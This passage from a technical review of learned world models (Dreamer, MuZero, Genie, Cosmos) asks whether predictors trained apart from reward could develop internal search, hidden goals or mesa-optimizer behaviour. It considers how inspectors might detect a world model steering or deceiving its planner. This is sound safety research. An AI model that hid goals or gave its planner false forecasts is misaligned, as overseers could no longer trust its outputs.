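In a further experiment, Keller and colleagues gave each pretrained world model a new actor, critic and reward predictor. They trained these parts for 5,000 updates with the world model frozen, then unfroze it and trained the agent on the real task. After that, the reward loss and the replayed critic loss changed the world model, as they do in ordinary DreamerV3.

The best agent had explored with Never Give Up, a method that rewards things that are new both within the current game and over all of training. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, it scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to match it.

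That comparison leaves out the five million steps of pretraining. With those steps included, the procedure used more experience than ordinary training for a single task, so it saves effort only if developers reuse the model for several tasks. The adapted model is also no longer an isolated predictor. Keller and colleagues did not test a version trained on the task with reward gradients still blocked, which a designer concerned about safety would most want to see.

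The new actor trained inside the fixed model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates. For the walker with images, more training always helped. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the zero-shot score but made the agent adapt less well to the real game afterwards. At 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score had stopped improving, and adaptation was much worse.

Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may be accurate about familiar situations but inaccurate about the steps needed for further progress. A policy that trains inside it for a long time becomes committed to situations the model already predicts well. This is a practical problem for plans that freeze a predictor and then optimise hard against it, and it can arise even if reward has never influenced the predictor.

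### Dreamer 4 and the diamond task

Hafner and colleagues tested whether learning to predict video prepares a network to act. They compared several agents on the Minecraft diamond task, in which each game lasts an hour and the player starts with no items in a new random world. None of the agents could practise in the game before the test.

One agent learned to imitate successful recordings from scratch. Another started from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text with much more data and computing power. A third started from Dreamer 4's video model and went through phase two's agent finetuning. The full Dreamer 4 agent had the same training as the third, followed by imagination training. The comparison also included VPT, an earlier imitation agent from OpenAI that learned from 270,000 hours of web video. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which each agent obtained an item.

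| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, finetuned | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from the video model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Full Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The video model was a better starting point than Gemma 3 for every item before the diamond. Each agent played 1,000 test games, so luck in those games is unlikely to explain the 5.7-percentage-point difference for the iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues conclude that predicting video teaches a network things about the world that also help it make decisions.

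This result supports the plan to train a predictor first, but it doesn't test isolation, because the policy and reward losses could still change the transformer's weights in phase two. Some of the video model's advantage may also come from seeing more Minecraft, since it had trained on the full collection of recordings, while the Gemma agent was finetuned only on the successful ones.

Imagination training raised the success rate for making an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. The transformer was frozen during that phase, so the whole improvement came from small policy and value networks learning to use it better. The task input mattered even more than imagination training, since an imitation agent built on the video model without that input made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games. Much of the knowledge needed to make one was of little use until the agent was given the next item to pursue.

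### Why a score can't reveal a goal

These experiments measure how much isolation lowers performance. In the cleanest case, Dreamer-CDP on Crafter, it lowered the score by about a fifth. The drop can be much larger in cluttered scenes, and it was close to zero for many of the simulated bodies. None of them measures whether the world model has a goal.

If a lookup table and a network with internal search made identical forecasts, a planner would earn the same score with either, so the score can't be used to tell whether a world model searches internally. The score is also an unreliable measure of the model's accuracy, since an agent learned faster with the optimistic grid model of Eysenbach and colleagues than with a perfect model.

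A change in score after a training signal is cut is just as ambiguous. When Dreamer-CDP lost its reward gradients, the world model may have stopped representing small but important objects. It may instead have stopped helping to choose actions, leaving that to the actor alone. Either change would lower the score, but the second would matter far more for safety.

To isolate the effect of reward gradients, researchers would have to train two models on the same data, one with those gradients and one without, and compare their forecasts and internal computations. The fixed-data test by Ma and colleagues comes closest. It showed that reward changed what a network could decode from the latent states. This is evidence about what information the model contains, but it leaves open whether the model searches for or steers toward particular outcomes.

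## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have found look-ahead inside networks that choose moves in chess and in a box-pushing puzzle. Studies of the world models in MuZero and Dreamer have mostly tested how accurate the models' predictions are and what information their latent states hold.

### MuZero's model depends on its policy

To find out how close MuZero's models come to value equivalence, He and colleagues trained MuZero agents on three games without randomness. They trained 30 on Cart Pole, where a moving cart must balance a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land safely, and 20 on Breakout, an Atari game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball.

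Their measure compares the real and predicted rewards for the same sequence of $h$ actions:

$$\text{error}=\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big|,$$

where $r$ is the reward from the game and $\hat r$ the model's forecast of it. In the corridor, "right, right, right" from square 2 earns a discounted total of 8.1. A model that predicts a final reward of 6 instead of 10 gets a total of 4.86, an error of 3.24.

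When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew for longer ones. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that had produced their training data. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern appeared in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices had become less varied.

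They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agents learned later. This limits planning, because a planner won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict the rewards that policy would earn.

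MuZero's search normally favours actions that its policy output rates as likely. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same initial probability. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search had to rely on the dynamics function. In Cart Pole, the unguided search worked somewhat, but much less well than a search using the game's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

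Restoring the policy's guidance helped. The search then improved on the raw policy by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not at all in Breakout. Part of the benefit comes from avoiding situations where the model makes larger errors. In Cart Pole, the guided search stayed closer to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model's errors were smaller.

None of this makes the model an agent. Its training data are enough to explain the pattern, since they contain many examples of what its agent tends to do and few of anything else. Similarly, a map drawn from one driver's trips would be detailed along that driver's commute and nearly blank elsewhere, even though the map has no goal. He and colleagues also measured only the size of each error, so their results don't show whether the models' ratings of unfamiliar actions were too high or too low. Ratings that were always too low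 would keep the agent to its usual actions, but a shortage of data could also cause such ratings.

This dependence is still a problem for Ruthenis's proposal to discard an agent's policy and train a new one on its world model. The model would be most reliable about situations and actions that the old policy favoured. A new policy with different aims would have to plan where the model's forecasts are worst, so the old aims would still affect its choices. He et al. suspect that models trained to predict observations would generalise better when data is scarce, but they didn't test any.

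### Turning latent states back into pictures

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, looked at what MuZero's latent states contain. They trained one agent for each of five games: Go on a small board, Gomoku (where players try to get five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. A decoder turned the latent states back into boards or screens.

The decoded stones were accurate for familiar positions in the board games. The decoded Atari screens had roughly the right outlines, but the ball in Breakout was missing and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred. The pictures got worse as the dynamics function predicted further ahead. After 20 imagined moves the stones were blurry, and in Atari the small moving objects degraded most. MuZero is trained to predict only five steps ahead, which may be why longer forecasts go wrong.

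The pictures Guei and colleagues decoded are probably clearer than an ordinary MuZero's would be, because they trained their decoder together with the agent, so the decoder's loss helped shape the latent states. Ye and colleagues froze their networks before fitting a decoder. In most of the games, Guei and colleagues' agents played about as well as agents trained without a decoder.

In Gomoku, some branches of the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won. The decoded boards became blurry in these branches, but the value forecasts were much more reliable. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the model still forecast a win for Black. On average, the values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The latent state therefore still encodes who has won, even when it no longer represents a legal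 board. This is clear evidence that it holds information about value, as MuZero's loss trains it to do.

Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero plays so well with an inaccurate model because its search averages the values of many imagined positions. In Go, some of these values were too high and others too low compared with the network's estimates for the real positions, so averaging 15 or 30 of them cancelled much of the error. If the model's dynamics were optimistic, the values would mostly be too high, and averaging wouldn't help. The benefit also has limits, since agents for Breakout and Ms. Pacman played worse when they ran thousands of simulations per move.

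### How much of the search ends up in the policy

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation per move, choosing actions from the policy output alone. More search improved its scores slightly, up to about 100 simulations. They suggest that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". In Go, more search made a much bigger difference.

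In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what search contributes at each stage. They compared versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the table, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full system scores 100.

| Use of search deeper than one step | Median score |
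|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Setting the policy's training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing moves in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit came during training. In a further experiment with fully trained agents, search during the final test added only 7.4 percentage points overall, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum. The agents of He and colleagues gained more, playing substantially better with search than without it in all three games.

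Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn whether or not the policy favours it. Scores collapsed even when the search used a perfect simulator of the game, so the learned value estimates must also have been poor for actions the agent seldom took. A planner that ignored the old policy would have trouble with MuZero's values as well as its dynamics function.

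A policy that scores well without external search may or may not be searching internally. As with the two noughts-and-crosses players, researchers can't tell from the scores, so they have to look inside the network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes a position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. Used this way, it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

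The network is a transformer with 15 layers. At every layer it keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, which gives researchers a natural place to look for future moves. Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. Each puzzle has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and then a third move, made by the player who moved first.

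Their first test was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer worked as well. They then reran the original puzzle with the activations for one square at one layer replaced by those from the altered board. If the network became much less likely to choose the winning move, that square held information it needed.

The square where the third move would land mattered far more than most others. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the first move's landing square and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

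Jenner and colleagues next looked for the connection that carries this information to the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. A single number controls this connection, and the network has about 1.5 million such numbers. When they set this one to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

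Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. It identified the landing square of the third move in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in 15% of puzzles when it used a copy of the network with random weights, so the first probe wasn't simply solving the puzzles itself.

The patching and the zeroed connection show that the network uses information about a future move to choose its current one. But Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play in each puzzle, and they note that they didn't test whether the network compares it with other lines. Internal search requires such a comparison, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence for it. The same network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven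 moves ahead, although this varies greatly from one position to another.

### When the final layers overrule the look-ahead

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed Leela's intermediate results after each layer through its output stage to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

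The look-ahead was still working. Probes could read the third move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the puzzles that the network solved, and cutting the connection in layer 12 again made the winning move less likely. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had failed before, but also to fail 129 that it had solved.

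The training loss did not reward this caution. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's developers use to produce training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. Their explanation is that safe play suits most ordinary games, and the network applies the same preference to rare positions where safe play is wrong.

If researchers inspecting a world model for hidden goals found that it had computed the correct forecast internally and then output a false one, that would not by itself show that the model was deceiving its planner. Leela's network does something similar, and a general preference learned from its training games is enough to explain it.

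### A puzzle solver that plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's recurrent network has no separate world model or search code, and it was trained with rewards for solving levels.

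Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, from the agent's activations, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board. The predicted moves also formed routes from boxes to targets.

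The agent's planned routes improved when it had more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. In some levels, the agent first formed a route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from such examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent has plans.

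To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the agent's activations so that the probes would read the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted a change as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using random probes.

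| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random probes | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely between runs, but the real probes did much better in every layer.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning procedure in an agent of the same design. The agent's network stores 96 grids of numbers, each covering the whole board, and they found that 59 of these grids hold planned paths. For example, a high number in one grid means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it to the right. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the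 other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path grids explains only part of this gap, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

The network builds paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If a box has two paths, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. This meets the definition of internal search, because the network develops several possible futures and selects one before it acts. The weights that extend the paths also encode where each push would take a box, so training on reward alone produced part of a dynamics model. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that capable agents contain world models.

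Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a term for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The agent's internal preference doesn't quite match its reward. The game deducts 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the path grids don't reflect a path's length. The agent usually chooses short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

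The mismatch was harmless here, and an agent trained on reward can be expected to pursue a goal. But nobody programmed the search, and it chooses between paths by a standard that differs from the reward the agent was trained on. If a similar search arose inside a predictor, its standard might also differ from accuracy.

### Predicting choices and predicting consequences

The chess network resembles a predictor more closely than the Sokoban agent does. Its developers trained it to match the moves chosen by an earlier version's search and to predict who won, rather than rewarding its moves. Learning to predict a skilled player's choices was therefore enough to produce look-ahead, so the network that predicts Mira's moves in the corridor could learn it too.

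A dynamics model has an easier task because it receives the action as an input. It can predict where the counter lands after "right" without evaluating whether going right is a good idea. The results from chess and Sokoban therefore give little reason to expect internal search in a network trained only to predict observations from given actions.

Many real predictors don't fit this description, because the observations they predict depend on choices they aren't given as inputs. A model of Ms. Pacman has to predict where the ghosts go, a model of street traffic has to predict other drivers, and Dreamer 4 has to predict the player's actions when a video doesn't record them. The more a predictor's training data depends on the choices of skilled agents, the more the predictor can gain from looking ahead as they do.

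MuZero's dynamics function is a mixed case because it receives each action as an input, but the policy loss also trains it, so it may partly judge moves itself. In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, although its network did less computation for each imagined position. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics function may add to the understanding of the position stored in the latent state. This is plausible, but a deeper understanding of a position needn't involve comparing possible futures. The studies by He, Guei and Hamrick and their colleagues don't test whether the dynamics function makes such comparisons.

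### Inside a small Dreamer model

Several of the experiments on Dreamer's losses also read information out of its latent states. Ma and colleagues recovered object positions, and Burchi and Timofte recovered pictures of the scene. Aadithiyan's *Reading the Room* (August 2026) tested whether the model keeps track of how inaccurate its recent forecasts have been.

Aadithiyan trained small versions of DreamerV3, with about 12 million weights, on three simulated control tasks. The divergence between the dynamics predictor's forecast and the encoder's description measures how surprised the model is. Aadithiyan calls the model confused if it has been surprised for several steps in a row, and measures this with a running count,

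$$C_t=\sum_i\gamma^i\,\mathbf 1[\mathrm{KL}_{t-i}>\text{median}].$$

The bracket is 1 for a step with above-median surprise and 0 otherwise. Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight on older steps shrinks, and is separate from the discount on rewards. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, a surprise ten steps ago counts about 60% as much as one now.

A probe trained to detect above-median surprise from the recurrent state followed this history. On the task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, the count explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, while the current step's surprise explained only 52%. The count explained 86% of the variation for a pendulum but only 26% for a robot arm.

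A harder test compared pairs of states with similar surprise on the current step but very different errors in reconstructing the observation. On the pole task, the probe ranked the state with the larger error higher 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 55% for disagreement among five separately trained models, a common measure of uncertainty. The probe was right 62% to 67% of the time on the robot arm, but only 32% to 40% on the pendulum, which is worse than guessing. Of the three tasks, only the pole task gave a clearly positive result.

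Aadithiyan also argues that the model uses this signal, but the evidence is weak. Removing the relevant direction from the recurrent state strongly changed the probe's output. It also changed the decisions of a probe-based rule for when to check a real observation instead of trusting the imagined one. Both results are unsurprising, because the edit removed what the probe reads. The same edit had no clear effect on how far the model's imagined futures drifted from reality or how well it reconstructed the next observation. The state holds a record of recent errors, but these experiments don't show that the model's own forecasts depend on it.

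Another result in the paper is more relevant to optimistic dynamics. On the pole task, states with a higher confusion score tended to come before imagined futures that overestimated the reward, with a correlation of about 0.48. Aadithiyan links this to 2026 work by Julia Berger and colleagues, who found that in unfamiliar situations the latent states of Dreamer-type models drift towards familiar, high-reward regions. This drift makes the imagined future look better than the real one, but it doesn't require the model to have a goal. A trained agent spends much of its time in rewarding situations, so a model that falls back on what it has seen most often will tend to predict high rewards.

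Neither Aadithiyan nor the studies of MuZero's dynamics function tested whether the model steers. Changing how the policy responds to a forecast would settle the question for the model of Eysenbach and colleagues. Aadithiyan ran every experiment on a laptop, so the same test would be practical for Dreamer models this small.

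## What learned video models show

Video world models learn mostly from recordings of people, so they learn human habits and aims along with physics, even if their developers never use a reward. Several of the newest models also choose actions or receive plans written by another AI, so they separate prediction from goals less than the first phase of Dreamer 4 does.

### From latent states to playable video

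An interactive video model generates a scene frame by frame while someone acts in it. The user starts with a text description or a picture, and the model produces each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that inaccuracies tend to accumulate because each new frame depends on earlier ones. The model has no stored map of the scene, so if the user walks away from a tree and comes back, the model has to work out where the tree was from earlier frames. Its visual memory goes back about a minute.

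DreamerV3 works on a much smaller scale, with Minecraft screens of 64 by 64 pixels. Dreamer 4 is built more like the large video models. Its tokenizer compresses each 360 by 640 pixel frame from 691,200 numbers to 8,192. The model uses the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, instead of a running memory like DreamerV3's.

The source of the data matters more for the question of goals. DreamerV3 learned Minecraft from about 1,400 hours of its own play, while a video model learns from what other people chose to do and to film. Goals can still influence a video model through its data, but they are the goals of those people rather than of the agent using the model.

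World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) calls Genie 3 a "renderer", which outputs pixels for people to look at. A "simulator" outputs the world's state in a form that programs can compute with, and a "planner" outputs actions. A renderer may draw a city that looks flawless from the air but becomes incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. This hardly matters in a film, but an agent trained in that city would learn the wrong lessons.

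### The leading systems in December 2026

These systems do different jobs, and no common benchmark ranks them. Google DeepMind's newest interactive model, Genie 4, came out on 27 October as a preview for selected testers. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and generates sound and dialogue. Google DeepMind's launch page, *Genie 4*, states that the model builds on the company's Gemini models but does not give its training data or losses, so outsiders can't check whether reward played any part in its training.

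NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, from June 2026, is a leading open model for robots and vehicles. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report, describes a single framework that generates video, runs simulations and chooses actions. Its developers report that versions with further training ranked first among open models for turning images into video and among robot policies in the RoboArena comparison. According to IT-Online, the training data included billions of samples of text, images, video, sound and recorded actions. NVIDIA has released the models, training scripts and datasets, so researchers could repeat parts of the training with one signal removed.

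Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts an encoding of the video instead of its pixels. Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* describes training in two phases, first on ordinary video without labels and then on a small amount of robot data. The Decoder reports that the second phase uses 62 hours of this data to train a dedicated predictor of how a robot's actions change the scene. Neither phase, as described, uses a task reward.

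| System | What it generates | What its developers disclose about training | Where goals can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Video and sound | No data or losses on the launch page | Text prompts and plans from Gemini |
| Cosmos 3 | Text, images, video, sound and actions | Technical report, training scripts and datasets | The model chooses actions itself |
| V-JEPA 2 | Encodings of future video | Two phases: unlabelled video, then robot data | A planner that uses the forecasts |
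| Dreamer 4 | Video, then also actions, rewards and values | Losses, datasets and tests | Policy and reward losses in phase two |

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey, describes the Genie, Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 families as products of large-scale self-supervised pretraining (learning from raw data without labels). That description still fits V-JEPA 2's first phase, but it no longer fits Cosmos 3 as well, because Cosmos 3 also learns from recorded actions and generates its own.

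### Other people's goals

A video without action labels shows what happened but not which keys the player pressed. To predict the next frame, a model has to average over everything the player might do:

$$p(x'\mid x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,a).$$

Here $x$ is the scene so far, $x'$ the next frame, $a$ an action and $\pi$ the player's policy. If the model receives the action, it only needs $p(x'\mid x,a)$, which describes how the game works. If it doesn't, it also needs $\pi$, which describes the player.

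Suppose Mira's counter is on square 3 of the corridor, and she goes right 90% of the time because the prize is there. A model that encodes the rules and receives her action as input can predict the next square perfectly, so encoding her goal wouldn't lower its loss. Without the action, a model that encodes only the rules has to give squares 2 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each, and its average loss is 0.69. Encoding Mira's goal as well can reduce the loss to 0.33. Training on unlabelled video therefore favours models that represent what people are trying to do. In a cooking video, for example, representing what the cook is making helps to predict the next step.

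Action labels remove this incentive only for the person whose actions they record. The model still has to predict what everyone else in the scene will do. Google DeepMind advertises Genie 4 as having characters that behave naturally and talk to the user and to each other, though it also lists interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem.

Modelling people in this way doesn't require a video predictor to have goals of its own. But a predictor that models people probably contains information about goals, even if it was trained without rewards.

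### How few action labels are enough

Hafner and colleagues measured how much of Dreamer 4's skill depends on action labels. They trained versions of the video model on the same 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, but supplied the players' actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all of those hours. Each version then generated the next 16 frames (0.8 seconds) of unfamiliar recordings, given the player's actual actions.

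The scores run from 0%, for a model trained without actions, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, or 0.4% of the collection, the model reached 53% on pixel accuracy and 75% on structural similarity. With 100 hours, it reached the 85% and 100% described earlier. The labelled hours came from the start of the dataset, so they covered fewer players and worlds than a random sample would have.

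In a second test, Hafner and colleagues checked whether the model could apply what it had learned about actions to places for which it had no action data. Most Minecraft play happens in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The game's other two dimensions are the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has black towers on yellow ground. The researchers split the recordings by the items that players handled and left out long free-play sessions, in case players had brought Nether blocks back to the Overworld. The model trained on video from all three dimensions but received actions only for the Overworld.

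In the Nether and the End, the model reached 76% on pixel accuracy and 80% on structural similarity. It needed training video of those places, since an earlier model trained only on Overworld video did poorly when it started from a Nether frame. The model apparently learned what the Nether looks like from the video and what the keys do from the Overworld labels.

The effect of pressing "forward" seems to transfer separately from what players usually do in a particular place, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep prediction and goals apart. However, the clips last less than a second, so much of the score probably reflects camera movement. The test actions also came from real players, so a model that relied on players' habits and partly ignored the keys would still score well whenever the player did the usual thing. Detecting this requires tests with unusual actions. Chu and colleagues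 list "intervention sensitivity", or responding correctly when the action changes, among the capabilities that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor.

### The walls that nobody built

The second Minecraft test by Hafner and colleagues comes closer to this. A human player tried 16 tasks inside each of several learned models of the game, starting from the same picture and using a mouse and keyboard. The tasks included digging a pit, riding a boat, and building a wall of planks three blocks wide and three high.

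| World model | Weights | Memory | Frames per second on one chip | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.1 billion | 1.0 s | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, small | 0.5 billion | 1.6 s | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, large | unpublished | 1.6 s | about 5 | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 2 billion | 9.6 s | 21 | 14 of 16 |

Dreamer 4's developers left out a fourth rival, MineWorld, because it was too slow to play. They also chose the tasks, but the gap between 14 and 5 is too wide to be luck.

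The large Oasis model, made by Decart and Etched, let the player place torches, open a door and fill a window with glass. But in the building tasks, after the player had placed a few blocks, it generated large structures that the player had never built. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion" and attribute it to a poor understanding of the game's mechanics.

Another possible explanation is that the model relied too much on what players usually do. People who place three planks in a row are usually building something, and in the recordings a wall or a house often follows. Such a model would generate the wall before the player had built it. In terms of the formula above, it would be using what it learned about $\pi$ when it should have been using the player's key presses.

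The two explanations can both be true, because a model that hasn't learned exactly what an action does has to predict what usually happens next. Memory could also matter. A block's placement drops out of Oasis's input after 1.6 seconds, so the model may be unable to infer how much the player has built. The systems differ in size, memory and training method, and the size of the large Oasis model is unknown, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

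Researchers could start the model with three planks on the ground, in different settings, and have the player do nothing. If the model has only learned the game's mechanics poorly, blocks should vanish or change about as often as they appear, and new ones should turn up in odd places. If it is completing what players usually intend, the additions should suit the surroundings, with the planks extending upwards beside a half-finished house and outwards at the edge of a ravine.

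Retraining the model would give stronger evidence. One copy could learn from recordings of ordinary play, and another from recordings of players told to stop building at random moments. The game's rules are the same in both sets, so if only the first copy adds walls, the cause is a habit learned from the players. A third copy with a longer memory would test whether forgetting causes the added walls.

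On the published evidence, players' habits probably contribute to the errors, because the errors look like things that players build. But Hafner and colleagues also saw the older models' images degrade and the item in the player's hand change, which no one's intentions would explain. Even clear evidence that intentions shape the errors would show only that the model represents what players tend to want. To show that the model steers players, researchers would need evidence that it adds walls because of what the walls lead the player to do.

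Genie 4 may have a similar tendency. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' comments on the launch videos. In one scene, a motorcyclist reportedly gains a helmet partway through, although the published prompt asked for a driver without one. Most riders on film presumably wear helmets, so the model may have reverted to the usual case. This is one observation from a promotional clip, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details drift in longer sessions.

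### A simulator that receives the plan

Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent that pursues goals in virtual worlds. They gave SIMA a goal, and SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3. They write that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and responds only to the agent's actions. At least while the system is running, the planner and its world model are separate in the way the safety proposal requires.

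Genie 4 gives up some of this. According to Gangwar, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the user's request into steps, watches the scene as it develops, and revises the steps if the user asks for something else. In a robotics experiment, Google DeepMind had another model, Gemini 4 Argon, write a detailed plan for a task and pass the steps to Genie 4 as text captions during video generation. Another model's plans can therefore enter Genie 4 through its input.

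How much this matters depends on the captions. "The robot closes its gripper" describes only an action, so the simulator still has to predict whether the cup comes up with the hand, whereas "The robot lifts the cup" includes the result. If Genie 4 draws whatever the caption describes, the robot will lift the cup even when its grip would have failed in reality. That suits a film-maker, but a robot trained in such a world could learn that its plans always work. Dreamer 4's developers blocked the task signal from the video forecast to prevent this kind of causal confusion. Google DeepMind has published no test of how often captioned actions fail in Genie 4 compared with reality.

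### Rewarding the video generator

Reward can also reach a video model through finetuning, which is further training after the main phase. A good example is *RLVR-World* (2025), by Jialong Wu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to improve a model that predicts videos of a robot arm. The model generates several continuations of the same recording, and a program scores each one by how closely it matches what really happened. Training then makes a continuation more or less likely according to its advantage,

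$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its score and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If four continuations score −1, −2, −3 and −6, their advantages are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. The best becomes more likely and the worst much less likely.

Before this finetuning, the model often copied earlier frames instead of predicting movement, which is an easy way to get most of a picture right. Afterward, it did so in about 10% of predictions, down from almost 50%, and its videos matched the recordings more closely.

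This reward measures the accuracy of the model's predictions, not the robot's success. A video of a dropped cup scores well if the robot really dropped it. The reward therefore doesn't favour optimistic forecasts, and the model stays about as separate from the robot's goals as it was before.

Reinforcement learning on accuracy changes which forecasts score best. Suppose a ball bounces left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. An ordinary prediction loss is lowest when the model gives those probabilities. If the model instead gets a point for each correct guess, it scores highest by always guessing "left", which averages 0.7 points, while guessing left and right at the true odds averages only 0.58. This training can therefore make a model overconfident and remove rare outcomes from its forecasts, which is a problem for a planner that needs to avoid rare disasters. Developers often add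 a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the effect.

The training is also more like a policy's. When a model generates several frames in a row and receives one score for all of them, an early frame gets credit for making later frames score well, which doesn't happen with an ordinary prediction loss on recorded frames. But the recording is fixed, so the model can raise its score only by matching it.

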